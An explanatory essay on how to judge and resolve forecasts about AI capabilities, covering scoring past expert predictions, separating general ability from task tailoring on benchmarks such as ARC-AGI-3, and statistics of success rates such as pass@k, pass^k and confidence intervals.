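In February 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities scored 32 short-term tasks from AI Impacts' 2016 survey. The scorer counted a task as feasible only if an AI system had publicly done it, because he couldn't tell what labs might have built if they had chosen to. He judged that AI systems had done 10 of the 32, with a 90% chance that the right number was between 7 and 15. He estimated that the experts surveyed had expected about 9, which would be a little too optimistic if the right number was 7 and much too pessimistic if it was 15.

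The change of definition probably made a difference. The experts had given a 90% chance that AI could beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds by then, and no system had done it. The scorer thought this was mainly because no lab had seriously tried. If so, the experts may have been right about what labs could do and lost points because labs worked on other things.

Readers of the post disagreed with some of the verdicts. For the strategy game StarCraft 2, the AI had to beat "the best human players" at least half the time, given a video of the screen. The AI system AlphaStar had beaten professionals, but nobody had shown that it could beat the best player under normal conditions, and it didn't work from the screen image. The scorer first counted the task as done and then changed his mind. One reader still thought either verdict was reasonable because AlphaStar had played with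 a speed limit that wasn't in the survey.

Another task was to write simple, readable sorting programs when "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Codex, a model that writes code, had seen plenty of sorting programs during training. The scorer applied "given" only to what the system receives when it starts the task, so Codex passed. A colleague who also counted the training data would have failed Codex.

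The standard for transcribing speech was how well a typical human does when listening to varied accents in a noisy place. The scorer judged that OpenAI's Whisper met this standard because it performed nearly as well as professional transcribers. One reader tried Whisper on a noisy sample, thought it did worse than a typical person, and would have judged that it failed.

The scorer changed the verdicts on two of the 32 tasks in all, which raised the experts' Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, so the two changes moved the experts a third of the way towards that score.

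### Who decides that the work is good enough

Success is hardest to judge in open-ended work, which has no answer key. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents work on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

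The agents did all the engineering, except that people had to patch one bug in the scaffold. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines. The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One author objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Both authors still found some minor results interesting. On the same evidence, a judge would accept the claims "AI can do the engineering of a research project" and "AI can produce a finding that interests experts", but reject the claim "AI can write a paper good enough for a top conference".

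Because the agents' model budget was stated, readers can also rule out a shortage of money as the reason for the rejections. Both agents finished with more than half of that budget unspent.

The authors knew the questions better than any ordinary reviewer, but they also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan add that they are known for their position in the debate about AI automating its own development. They recruited collaborators who don't all share it. The team repeated one of the projects with a different model and scaffold and got similar results.

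An AI reviewer inside the agents' scaffold gave some support to the authors' verdict. It never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that it may reject every paper, a possibility they couldn't rule out because they had no good paper to test it on. Another AI tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. If a criterion requires only that "a reviewer" accept the paper, a developer could choose a lenient one.

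Ordinary peer review would remove the bias of judges who know that an AI wrote the paper, but it is unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Kirgis and colleagues also warn that a developer can submit many cheaply produced AI papers and report only the acceptances. A criterion based on acceptance should therefore count every submission.

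Automatic graders make mistakes too. A coding test can reject a working program because it names a function differently from the model answer, and an answer key can contain a typing error. Suppose a grader rejects a fraction *a* of correct results and accepts a fraction *b* of wrong ones. A system with true success rate *s* will then have a measured rate of

s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

If a grader rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, a system that succeeds 95% of the time scores about 91%, and a perfect system scores 95%. A system that succeeds 1% of the time scores about 11%, and about nine in ten of its answers marked correct are wrong. Before setting a threshold, the writer should have people check a sample of passes and failures by hand. The criterion should also include a rule for runs that reach the right answer by cheating.

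### Rewriting the birthday party

Cotra's party prediction can be turned into a question that two judges would settle alike. One version is that, by the end of 2027, an AI product will have successfully organised at least 45 of 50 children's birthday parties in a trial with these rules:

- An organisation with no stake in the product recruits families in five cities who want a party for 15 to 25 guests within two months, and draws 50 of them by lot. If a family gives up on the product, that counts as a failure. If a family cancels because of illness or something else unrelated to the organising, the organisation draws a replacement.
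- All the families use the same product, in the version on public sale when the trial starts and with its standard settings. The maker learns nothing about them beforehand.
- A parent writes one message of up to 300 words and connects an email account, a calendar and a payment card. The parent may then spend 15 minutes in total answering questions, and nobody else helps.
- The product costs the family no more than $100, apart from the party itself, and sends the invitations within a day.
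- A party succeeds if every invited family receives the right time and place, the guest list matches the replies, the food suits the number of guests and their diets, the cake and decorations arrive on time, and the total stays within the parent's budget. One miss makes it a failure.
- Two assessors independently check the emails, the receipts and a short form from the parent. A third settles any disagreement.
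- Paid human organisers first do the same for 50 other families. If they succeed at fewer than 45 parties, the organisation lowers the threshold to their number before the AI trial begins.
- If nobody completes a trial by the deadline, the question is void.

Under these rules, it no longer matters whether someone has quietly used AI to organise a party, or whether an expert could have built a better scaffold. But someone has to pay for a trial with 100 real parties. A question writer with less money could use 20 families in one city and accept a less certain result.

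Some forecasters will want to know about the earlier point when a party first becomes possible with expert preparation and a large budget. They should ask that as a separate question, with different rules on help, cost and the number of successes required, so that one early success doesn't settle the question about ordinary families.

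## Telling general ability from tailoring to the task

Tailoring an AI system means fitting the training, tools, prompts, hints or choice of cases to a particular task. A consultant who spends three weeks adapting a bookkeeping system to one supplier's invoices is tailoring it. This is ordinary, honest engineering. It misleads people only when they take the result as evidence about tasks that nobody prepared the system for.

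### Six forms of tailoring and a check for each

| Form | Example with invoices | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Training for the task | The vendor trains the model on a million invoices | Try a neighbouring task that the training left out, such as purchase orders |
| A scaffold built for the task | The consultant's software knows where the largest supplier prints the tax | Run the same model in a generic scaffold, one that people also use for unrelated work |
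| Hints in the prompt | The instructions mention that two suppliers have similar names | Have someone who hasn't seen the cases write the prompt again |
| Chosen cases | The vendor tests only clean, typed invoices | Use the next 100 to arrive, or let an outsider draw them by lot |
| Human steering | An engineer restarts the run when it picks the wrong account | Log every message, restart and correction, and report the rate without them |
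| Answers in the training data | The test invoices and their entries were on a public website | Use cases written after the model's training ended |

A check for one kind of tailoring can miss another. New invoices from the largest supplier would expose memorised answers but not software built around that supplier's layout, because the new invoices have the same layout.

Training is the hardest form of tailoring to detect from outside. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives an example from the Foundation's earlier puzzles, which are coloured grids given to models as numbers. The Foundation's prompt didn't name the test or explain which number stood for which colour, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning.

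The puzzles in the official test were private, but a developer can tailor a model to the test without them. The developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that worked. The Foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. The colours are good evidence that Gemini had seen puzzles of this kind, but they don't show how much of its score came from that.

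### Chollet's argument that developers can buy skill

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed those puzzles, argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task doesn't by itself show intelligence. Developers can produce that skill by writing the rules and strategies they know into the program, or by supplying practice data that covers nearly every case the system will face. At the extreme, a table listing the right answer to every expected case would perform perfectly on those cases and fail on any others. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge and the amount of practice it had.

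A program for the card game Slay the Spire 2 shows how much practice developers can give a system on a single task. In the game, released in March 2026, a single player builds a deck of cards over three acts of fights without knowing which cards or enemies will come next. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDefect*, trained a separate network for each of six characters on 1.3 to 6.7 billion decisions. A full run with one of the characters takes about 800 decisions, so each network's practice was equivalent to roughly 1.6 to 8 million runs.

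They also supplied prior knowledge, including data on every card and the damage it would do at that moment. When they removed the information that identifies cards, relics (items with permanent effects) and enemies, the network they tested won no runs. Removing only the computed consequences, such as damage, lowered its win rate by 8.3 percentage points.

At the highest standard difficulty, the finished networks won 62% to 77% of runs on shuffles they had never practised. Human players of all levels win 11% to 20% of the runs they upload at that difficulty. On a public livestream, the networks won 645 of 866 runs, almost exactly the number expected from their test results.

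This is routine performance at one game, because the success rate held up across hundreds of new cases. Someone who only wants the game played well has no reason to care how the networks got their skill. But the result is little evidence that the same system could learn a different game, since it needed a separate network even for each new character. Tailoring therefore counts against a claim about the system's general ability, but not against a claim that it can do the task.

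### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The Foundation built ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to test general ability. It consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells players the rules or the goal, so they have to work them out by playing. The Foundation had ten people try each game and considered a game for the test only if at least two of them finished it.

The score on each level depends on how many actions the system takes compared with a human baseline:

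level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

A system that takes 100 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 scores 1% for that level. The Foundation caps the scores and gives more weight to later levels. The total is not a success rate, because a system that finished every level but always took about 26% more actions than the baseline would score roughly 63%.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, both on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

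The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. A model can carry notes from one move to the next, but it has to decide what to write in them. The Provider Adapter also uses memory features designed by the model's maker. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and uses what OpenAI calls compaction, which summarises the earlier part of a long conversation. Neither harness explains the games to the model.

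The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it. The two headline figures also come from different reasoning settings. With both at the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in Standard and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. It still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", so memory mattered more than extra reasoning on these games.

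The fair comparison between Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. Many people, including The Next Web in its launch coverage, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, as the outlet later acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats even smaller changes, such as rewriting the description of an ARC-AGI-3 game or leaving out its images, as creating a different test environment.

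Harnesses built for particular games may not work on others. Before the release, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a version of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of these. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that success on games the designers have seen doesn't extend to unseen ones. That is a little too strong for this example, because the harness helped on TR87, which wasn't one of the three target games. But it didn't help on BP35, which wasn't a target either, so it couldn't be relied on to work on another new game.

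The Foundation also released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players. A program can therefore get a perfect score on the public games without being able to learn games.

Comparing scores on public and private games can reveal tailoring, but only if we know how hard each set is for an unprepared system. The public games are easier than the private ones according to the Foundation's paper, but harder than the private games used for leading models according to ARC Prize's current testing policy. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones, but without knowing the sets' relative difficulty, we can't tell whether familiarity helped.

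### Pokémon and Slay the Spire

Ajeya Cotra's prediction about Pokémon ruled out special training and allowed "only a generic scaffold". On Planned Obsolescence, she counts two successes. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over several months, and Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June, after about 50 hours of play.

Cotra's use of "generic" allowed for some help, up to as much hand-holding as the scaffold provides in Claude Plays Pokémon, a project in which Claude models play the game in public. The models had probably also read many guides to Pokémon Red and FireRed, since Red dates from 1996 and FireRed is a remake of it. The two finishes show that general models can get through a very long game without special training. They are weaker evidence that the models can learn an unfamiliar game, and they don't give a success rate.

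Cotra chose Slay the Spire 2 for her harder prediction partly because there was less to memorise about it than about the first game. She judged the prediction unmet partly because the agent described in *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a scaffold that was highly specific to the game. Before each major decision, the scaffold gives a language model the legal moves, the relevant rules, and strategic advice written for that kind of situation. It can also add summaries of earlier games.

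At the lowest of 11 difficulty levels, the agent won 3 of 10 games without the stored rules, summaries and advice, and 6 of 10 with the advice switched on. Cheng and colleagues say that ten games per version are too few to be sure the advice helped.

According to Cotra, the agent won 0 of 21 games two levels up. Bad luck can't explain that, because if the agent still had a 60% chance of winning each game, it would lose 21 in a row less than once in 200 million tries. Even with a 31% chance, about the lowest rate that fits the 6 wins in 10, it would do so only about once in 2,400 tries. But Cheng and colleagues also describe versions that updated their memory between games, moved up a level after each win, and got as far as attempting levels 6 to 8, so the 0 of 21 probably doesn't apply to every version of the agent.

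By the autumn, general models without a scaffold made for the game were doing better than earlier models had done with one. Chen and colleagues cite an October report in which the best of them won up to 35% of runs at the highest difficulty, operating the computer through a general harness. The models and game versions differed, so this doesn't show that the special scaffold hurt performance. Comparing the 35% with AlphaDefect's 62% to 77% gives a rough idea of how much billions of practice decisions can still improve results.

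### When a test gives the system too little help

Removing all help can cause the opposite error. A capable model may look incapable if testers do too little to bring out its best performance, which is called elicitation.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that this happened to GPT-5.6 Sol. After Sol's low score, staff read records of its games. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been.

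OpenAI had an interest in a higher score and tested on public games. But the two settings contain no information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. These facts suggest that the settings weren't tailored to the games, as do Astra's later results on unpublished games.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without one company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. That is a good reason to publish the Standard score, but not to treat it as the most a model can do. Sol's 38.3% also doesn't show that it was better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which has a verified score of 30.16% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), because the two models played different games in different harnesses.

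Some researchers think better general-purpose scaffolds would reveal much more of what AI systems can do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) makes this argument for large software engineering (SWE) jobs whose results are easy to check. A good scaffold has the model write tests and then keep improving its program against them, so early mistakes do little damage. On two such projects, the author judged that the AI did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful human work, though the code was poor and one of the programs was mostly worse than the best existing alternative.

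In the same post, however, the author expects better scaffolds to help moderately at most on METR's test tasks, a widely used set for measuring how long a job AI can handle, because the models run into real limits there. The models' poor judgement was also the biggest obstacle when he tried to automate small research projects, and scaffolding only partly made up for it.

Logs can help evaluators tell a weak model from a bad setup. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff wrote down a winning strategy for each public game and had AI coding tools compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. If a model works out the right rule but the harness then deletes it, the evaluator should fix the harness and rerun the test. If the model never finds the rule even with its full history in view, it is more reasonable to conclude that it can't do the task.

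### Which preparation belongs to the system

A judge should credit a system for its ordinary tools but not for the three weeks a consultant spent tailoring it to the task. A workable rule is to count preparation as the system's own if it serves many tasks and people finalized it before they knew the test cases. Any other preparation is tailoring, and anyone reporting the result should mention it.

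OpenAI's memory features meet both conditions. People use them for all kinds of work, and although OpenAI had tried them on the public games, the 99.9% result came from other games. AlphaDefect's training meets the first condition but not the second, because it serves only one game. The training should fail if the question is how well general systems handle new games, but a criterion for playing this game well should drop the second condition.

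*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.6 completed all the public games. It also reports that a different model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then scored 96.42 with the help of manuals GPT-5.6 had written. These manuals count as tailoring to the task, even though an AI wrote them, because they gave Gemini instructions for the same games it played.

AVO, an agent from the chip maker NVIDIA, is harder to judge. It was built to write fast code for graphics chips, but it also scored 100 on the same public games. Using one design for two such different jobs is some evidence of general ability. But anyone could study the public games beforehand, and the same design can be given new instructions for each job. An outsider could settle the question by running the software, unchanged, on private games.

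In the Redwood experiments, the author spent an hour or two writing guidance on goals, measures and tools, and reused much of it on other tasks, so the guidance largely passes the rule. His reminders to keep going and clean up the code don't pass, because he gave them in response to what the AI was doing on that particular task.

The rule needs an addition when the model does its own preparation. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) gave models a fixed set of coding tools and had each build its own harness for ARC-AGI-3, play five games with it, and revise it twice. Across 27 attempts, scores ranged from zero to nearly perfect, and even a strong harness could get worse or fail to generalise after a revision. Whatever a system builds for itself during an attempt should count as part of the attempt, as long as the budget covers the time and money spent building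 it. But a harness that a model has revised after playing five games is tailored to those five, so its generality has to be tested on other games.

"Many tasks" is still vague. A simpler resolution criterion is to require a product that was already on general sale, as the birthday party trial does. The maker could still have trained it for parties in general, so anyone interested in general ability should also give the product a few jobs its maker is unlikely to have expected.

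### Predicting success on tasks nobody has tried

Nobody can test a system on every unexpected task, so a method called ADeLe, which researchers published in *Nature* in April 2026, tries to predict the results. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the researchers score each task on 18 scales for how much it demands of abilities such as attention and reasoning, and for how unusual it is. They then run a model on many scored tasks and build an ability profile that shows where on each scale it starts to fail. To predict how the model will do on a new task, they score the task's demands and compare them with the profile.

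For invoices, such a profile might show that a model handles long documents well enough but fails when it has to combine several unusual tax rules. A bookkeeper could then expect trouble with invoices from certain foreign suppliers before trying the model on any of them. The method also helps explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason. Tests differ in how much reasoning they require, so a model can pass the easier ones and still fail the harder ones.

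Cambridge Judge Business School calls ADeLe's predictions accurate but gives no percentage. A percentage would also need a baseline, because if a model succeeds on 90% of tasks, someone who knows nothing about the tasks can be right 90% of the time by always predicting success. A better test is whether the model succeeds on about 80% of the new tasks to which ADeLe gives an 80% chance of success, and on far fewer of those to which it gives a low chance.

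A profile also depends on the scaffold the model was tested in. A profile based on Astra's games in the Standard harness would probably have predicted many failures that didn't happen in the Provider Adapter.

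## Measuring how often the system succeeds

Two honest teams can test the same bookkeeping system and publish very different success rates. One team may count an invoice as a success if any of three tries worked, while the other tries each invoice once. One team may also leave out runs that crashed. Readers can compare the published rates only if they know how each team ran and scored its test and how far off its figure could be.

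### Running the test

Suppose someone wants to know how often the standard bookkeeping product succeeds on small firms' invoices. A sound test could go like this:

1. Draw 60 invoices by lot from all those that arrived at 20 firms over several months.
2. Before the first run, fix the product version, its settings, the instructions, the marking rule and the number of attempts.
3. Try each invoice five times, resetting the accounts each time so that nothing carries over from earlier tries.
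4. Do the same again with the instructions in different words and the surroundings slightly changed, for example with dates in another format or the ledger's columns in another order.
5. Publish the result of every attempt, including runs that went over the time limit.

Fixing the number of attempts in advance matters because results vary by chance. A tester who is free to stop at any time could stop after a lucky run of successes and report a success rate that is too high.

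The tester needs to try each invoice more than once to tell whether the product would get it right again. If she only wanted the average success rate, she would learn more from 300 different invoices than from 60 invoices tried five times each. She should also report the rate for each wording separately, because customers won't know which wording worked best.

### At least once, or every time

Repeated attempts support two quite different measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a system makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimates for that task are

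pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and n must be at least k. The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks.

For example, the product might book an invoice correctly in 7 of 10 attempts. With k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three of those attempts. All three succeeded in 35 of them, and all three failed in one. So pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%, and pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%.

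Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that calculating pass@k directly from the observed success rate, instead of counting, gives too low a figure on average. By the same reasoning, this shortcut gives too high a figure for pass^k on average. With the 70% success rate here, it gives 1 − 0.3³ = 97% for pass@3 and 0.7³ = 34% for pass^3.

The estimates also assume that the attempts are independent and that n is reasonably large compared with k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against setting n to the number of tests that a single program has to pass, since those tests all check the same attempt.

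Pass@k is a fair measure of usefulness only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex on 164 short programming problems, and it solved 37.7% with one attempt each. With 100 attempts each, at least one program was correct for 77.5% of the problems, but finding it required running the tests that defined success. When the researchers instead submitted the program the model gave the highest average probability, it was correct for only 44.5% of the problems.

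A customer who asks for a refund needs the first attempt to work. For jobs like this, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. The benchmark has agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, and checks whether each conversation leaves the company's database as it should be. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in single attempts, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

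Newer models, tested on different tasks, still show a gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. In *E-Bench* (2026), where agents use software tools to make exact changes to a product's data, Kimi-K3 had the highest average of the 11 models tested, 73.8%. It solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and 58.8% in all three (pass^3). An announcement could truthfully report any of these three figures as the system's score.

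### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents both succeed in 50% of their attempts. Agent A solves the same half of the tasks every time and never solves the others. Agent B has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@10 | 50% | 99.9% |
| Pass^10 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Chance of solving ten different tasks in a row, drawn at random | 0.1% | 0.1% |

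A test with one attempt per task can't distinguish these agents. One more attempt per task would reveal the difference, because A would get the same result twice on every task, while B's two results would differ on about half of them.

Which agent is better depends on the work. If a program can check each answer, B is far more useful, since it will eventually solve almost any task. If nobody can check, a user may prefer A, as long as she can learn which tasks it fails and do those herself. For example, A would get a regular supplier's monthly bill either right every month or wrong every month, so she would soon know whether to handle that bill herself.

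Pass^k measures repeated attempts at the same task, though it is often misread as measuring success across different tasks. An office mostly receives different invoices. If the next ten are a random draw, the chance that the system handles all of them correctly depends only on its average success rate, so A and B do equally badly in the last row of the table. A forecaster interested in a stream of new cases should therefore look first at the average, and use pass^k to find out whether the system keeps failing the same tasks.

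### What ten attempts can tell

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports.

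The success rate appears to have doubled in a month. We need a confidence interval for each result to see how much chance could have contributed. A confidence interval is a range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result. If testers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, at least about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

One way to calculate the interval, the Clopper-Pearson method, excludes true rates that would make a result so high or so low unlikely. A model with a true rate of 7% would finish three or more times out of ten in only about 2.5% of experiments, and a model with a true rate of 65% would finish three times or fewer about as rarely. The 95% interval for 3 out of 10 is therefore about 7% to 65%. For 6 out of 10, it is about 26% to 88%.

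The two intervals overlap a great deal, but that doesn't prove that nothing changed, so it is better to compare the counts directly. If the two versions were equally good, chance would give the newer one six or more of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The counts alone therefore don't establish a rise in the success rate. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%.

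AISI had other evidence that the newer version was better. The newer version finished a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before. Counting the steps completed in each run gives more information than counting only complete successes. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

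These intervals only cover chance variation on one simulated network. Ten attempts at one case are weak evidence about other cases. The networks in AISI's tests also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the model's success rate against a well-defended company could be much lower.

The usual textbook interval is the measured success rate plus or minus about two standard errors. It works badly for small tests. If a system succeeds in 10 out of 10 attempts, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though ten attempts can't show that the system never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) therefore advises against it when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses the Wilson interval for pass/fail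 results.

The Wilson interval is usually a little narrower than the Clopper-Pearson interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 out of 10 and 31% to 83% for 6 out of 10, so the conclusion about AISI's counts is the same. For the bookkeeper whose product got 71 of 100 invoices right, it is 61% to 79%. She can be fairly sure that the product falls short of 95%, but she doesn't know whether it would get two thirds or three quarters of her invoices right.

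### How many successes in a row are enough

Sometimes a tester only needs to know whether the success rate is above some threshold r. If every attempt succeeds, she can show this with 95% confidence by running enough attempts that a system with a rate of exactly r would succeed at all of them less than 5% of the time. For r = 80%, she needs 14 attempts, because 0.8^14 is 4.4%, while 0.8^13 is 5.5%.

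| Rate to be exceeded | Unbroken successes needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

The number of attempts needed to show a given success rate is roughly proportional to one divided by the failure rate, so showing a rate above 99% takes about ten times as many attempts as showing one above 90%. A tester who allows one failure needs 46 attempts to show a rate above 90%, compared with 29 if there are no failures.

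An evaluator has to choose the number of attempts and the number of failures allowed before testing begins. If she can restart the count after each failure, even a poor system will eventually pass. For example, a system that succeeds half the time will take 62 attempts on average to produce five successes in a row.

The table also applies only if the cases are independent. Suppose all 29 invoices come from one supplier and have the same layout. The product will probably get all of them right or all of them wrong, depending on whether it can read that layout. The 29 results are good evidence about that supplier, but for a claim about small firms' invoices in general they count as little more than one case.

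Most tests fall somewhere between one case and 29. A standard approximation for N results in groups of m is

effective number of results = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between results in the same group. Take 100 attempts, ten at each of ten invoices. If repeated attempts at an invoice are no more alike than attempts at different invoices, ρ is 0 and all 100 count in full. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 18 independent results. With agent A, which always does the same thing on the same task, ρ is 1 and they are worth ten.

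This formula helps when planning a test, but it can't make a test with only a few groups reliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* reports that standard intervals for grouped data also fail when there is little data. A cautious tester can draw one invoice from each supplier and use the table without adjusting it.

### The same computer tasks, ten times each

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, April 2026) examines why agents that complete a task once often fail when they try it again. The tests used OSWorld, a set of ordinary tasks in office software, web pages and operating systems. When Agent S3, running on GPT-5, tried each task ten times, it solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times.

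The system never solved about 22% of the tasks and solved about 42% only some of the time, which puts it between agents A and B. In a set of three runs per task, it succeeded in 57.6% of attempts and solved 45.4% of the tasks all three times. If it had had a 57.6% chance of solving each task, it would have solved only about 19% of them all three times.

To make results more consistent, the researchers stopped three smaller models from picking tokens at random. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for two of the models and fell for the third. It remained below the average success rate for all three models, so random token choice wasn't the only cause of the inconsistency.

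Cosmetic changes to the computer's surroundings also made some difference. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7% when two of the runs had altered surroundings. GPT-5's share fell by less, which could have been chance, and Kimi 2.5's hardly changed.

Clearer instructions helped more. The researchers rewrote each task to say explicitly what would count as success, while trying not to make it trivial.

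| Model | Solved in all three runs, original instructions | Solved in all three runs, clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |

In some of the original failures, then, the system probably read a vague request sensibly, but the grader didn't accept that reading. But the researchers wrote the clearer versions with the help of the grading program, which ordinary users wouldn't have, so the new figures may overstate what users could gain by wording their requests more clearly. A forecaster could reasonably treat the original figures as the success rate for vague requests, and the new ones as roughly the best that careful wording could achieve.

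### One success in fifteen research projects

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents a much harder job. The researchers took five machine-learning papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the scoring programs and the older methods used for comparison. An agent then had to invent a method that beat the best older one, called the baseline. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, tried each project three times, and each main run was limited to 12 hours and $10 of model use.

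The system beat the baseline in one run out of 15, or 6.7%. Across the projects' 39 sub-tasks, it produced valid results for only 26.5% on average. Most of the time it got experiments running but didn't finish them, or finished with a method worse than the one it started with.

The one success, on explaining predictions about data that change over time, was impressive. The agent scored 0.589 on one of the project's two measures, compared with 0.448 for the baseline and 0.463 for the method in the published paper. On the other measure, its best score was 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573. The run counts as a success because ResearchGym averages the two measures. Since there was only one success in 15, the headline result depends on that choice of scoring.

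Reporting only the best of three runs would have nearly doubled the agent's score. Its runs averaged 0.39 of the published methods' scores, while its best runs averaged 0.76. On one project its mean accuracy was 31% and its best was 80%, still below the baseline's 87%.

A confidence interval for 1 success in 15 runs would go from about 0.2% to 32%, and even that assumes the runs are independent, whereas the agent succeeded in one of three runs on one project and in none of the 12 on the others. The study is good evidence that this agent rarely beat the baseline on these five projects, but five projects are too few to estimate a rate for machine-learning research in general. OpenAI has also released several stronger models since GPT-5. Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, and found a similar gap between the best results and the usual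 ones.

### Does reliability follow from capability?

Success rates have risen quickly, which raises the question of whether consistency has risen too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks, in which other researchers had found errors.

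The researchers ran each model on each task five times. They also ran every task in five other wordings, made tools fail at random, and changed the names and formats the tools used. After each task, they asked the model how confident it was. From these runs they calculated 12 measures covering consistency, robustness to changes, how well a model's confidence predicts its success, and how much harm its failures cause.

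Their measure of whether a model's results repeat is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

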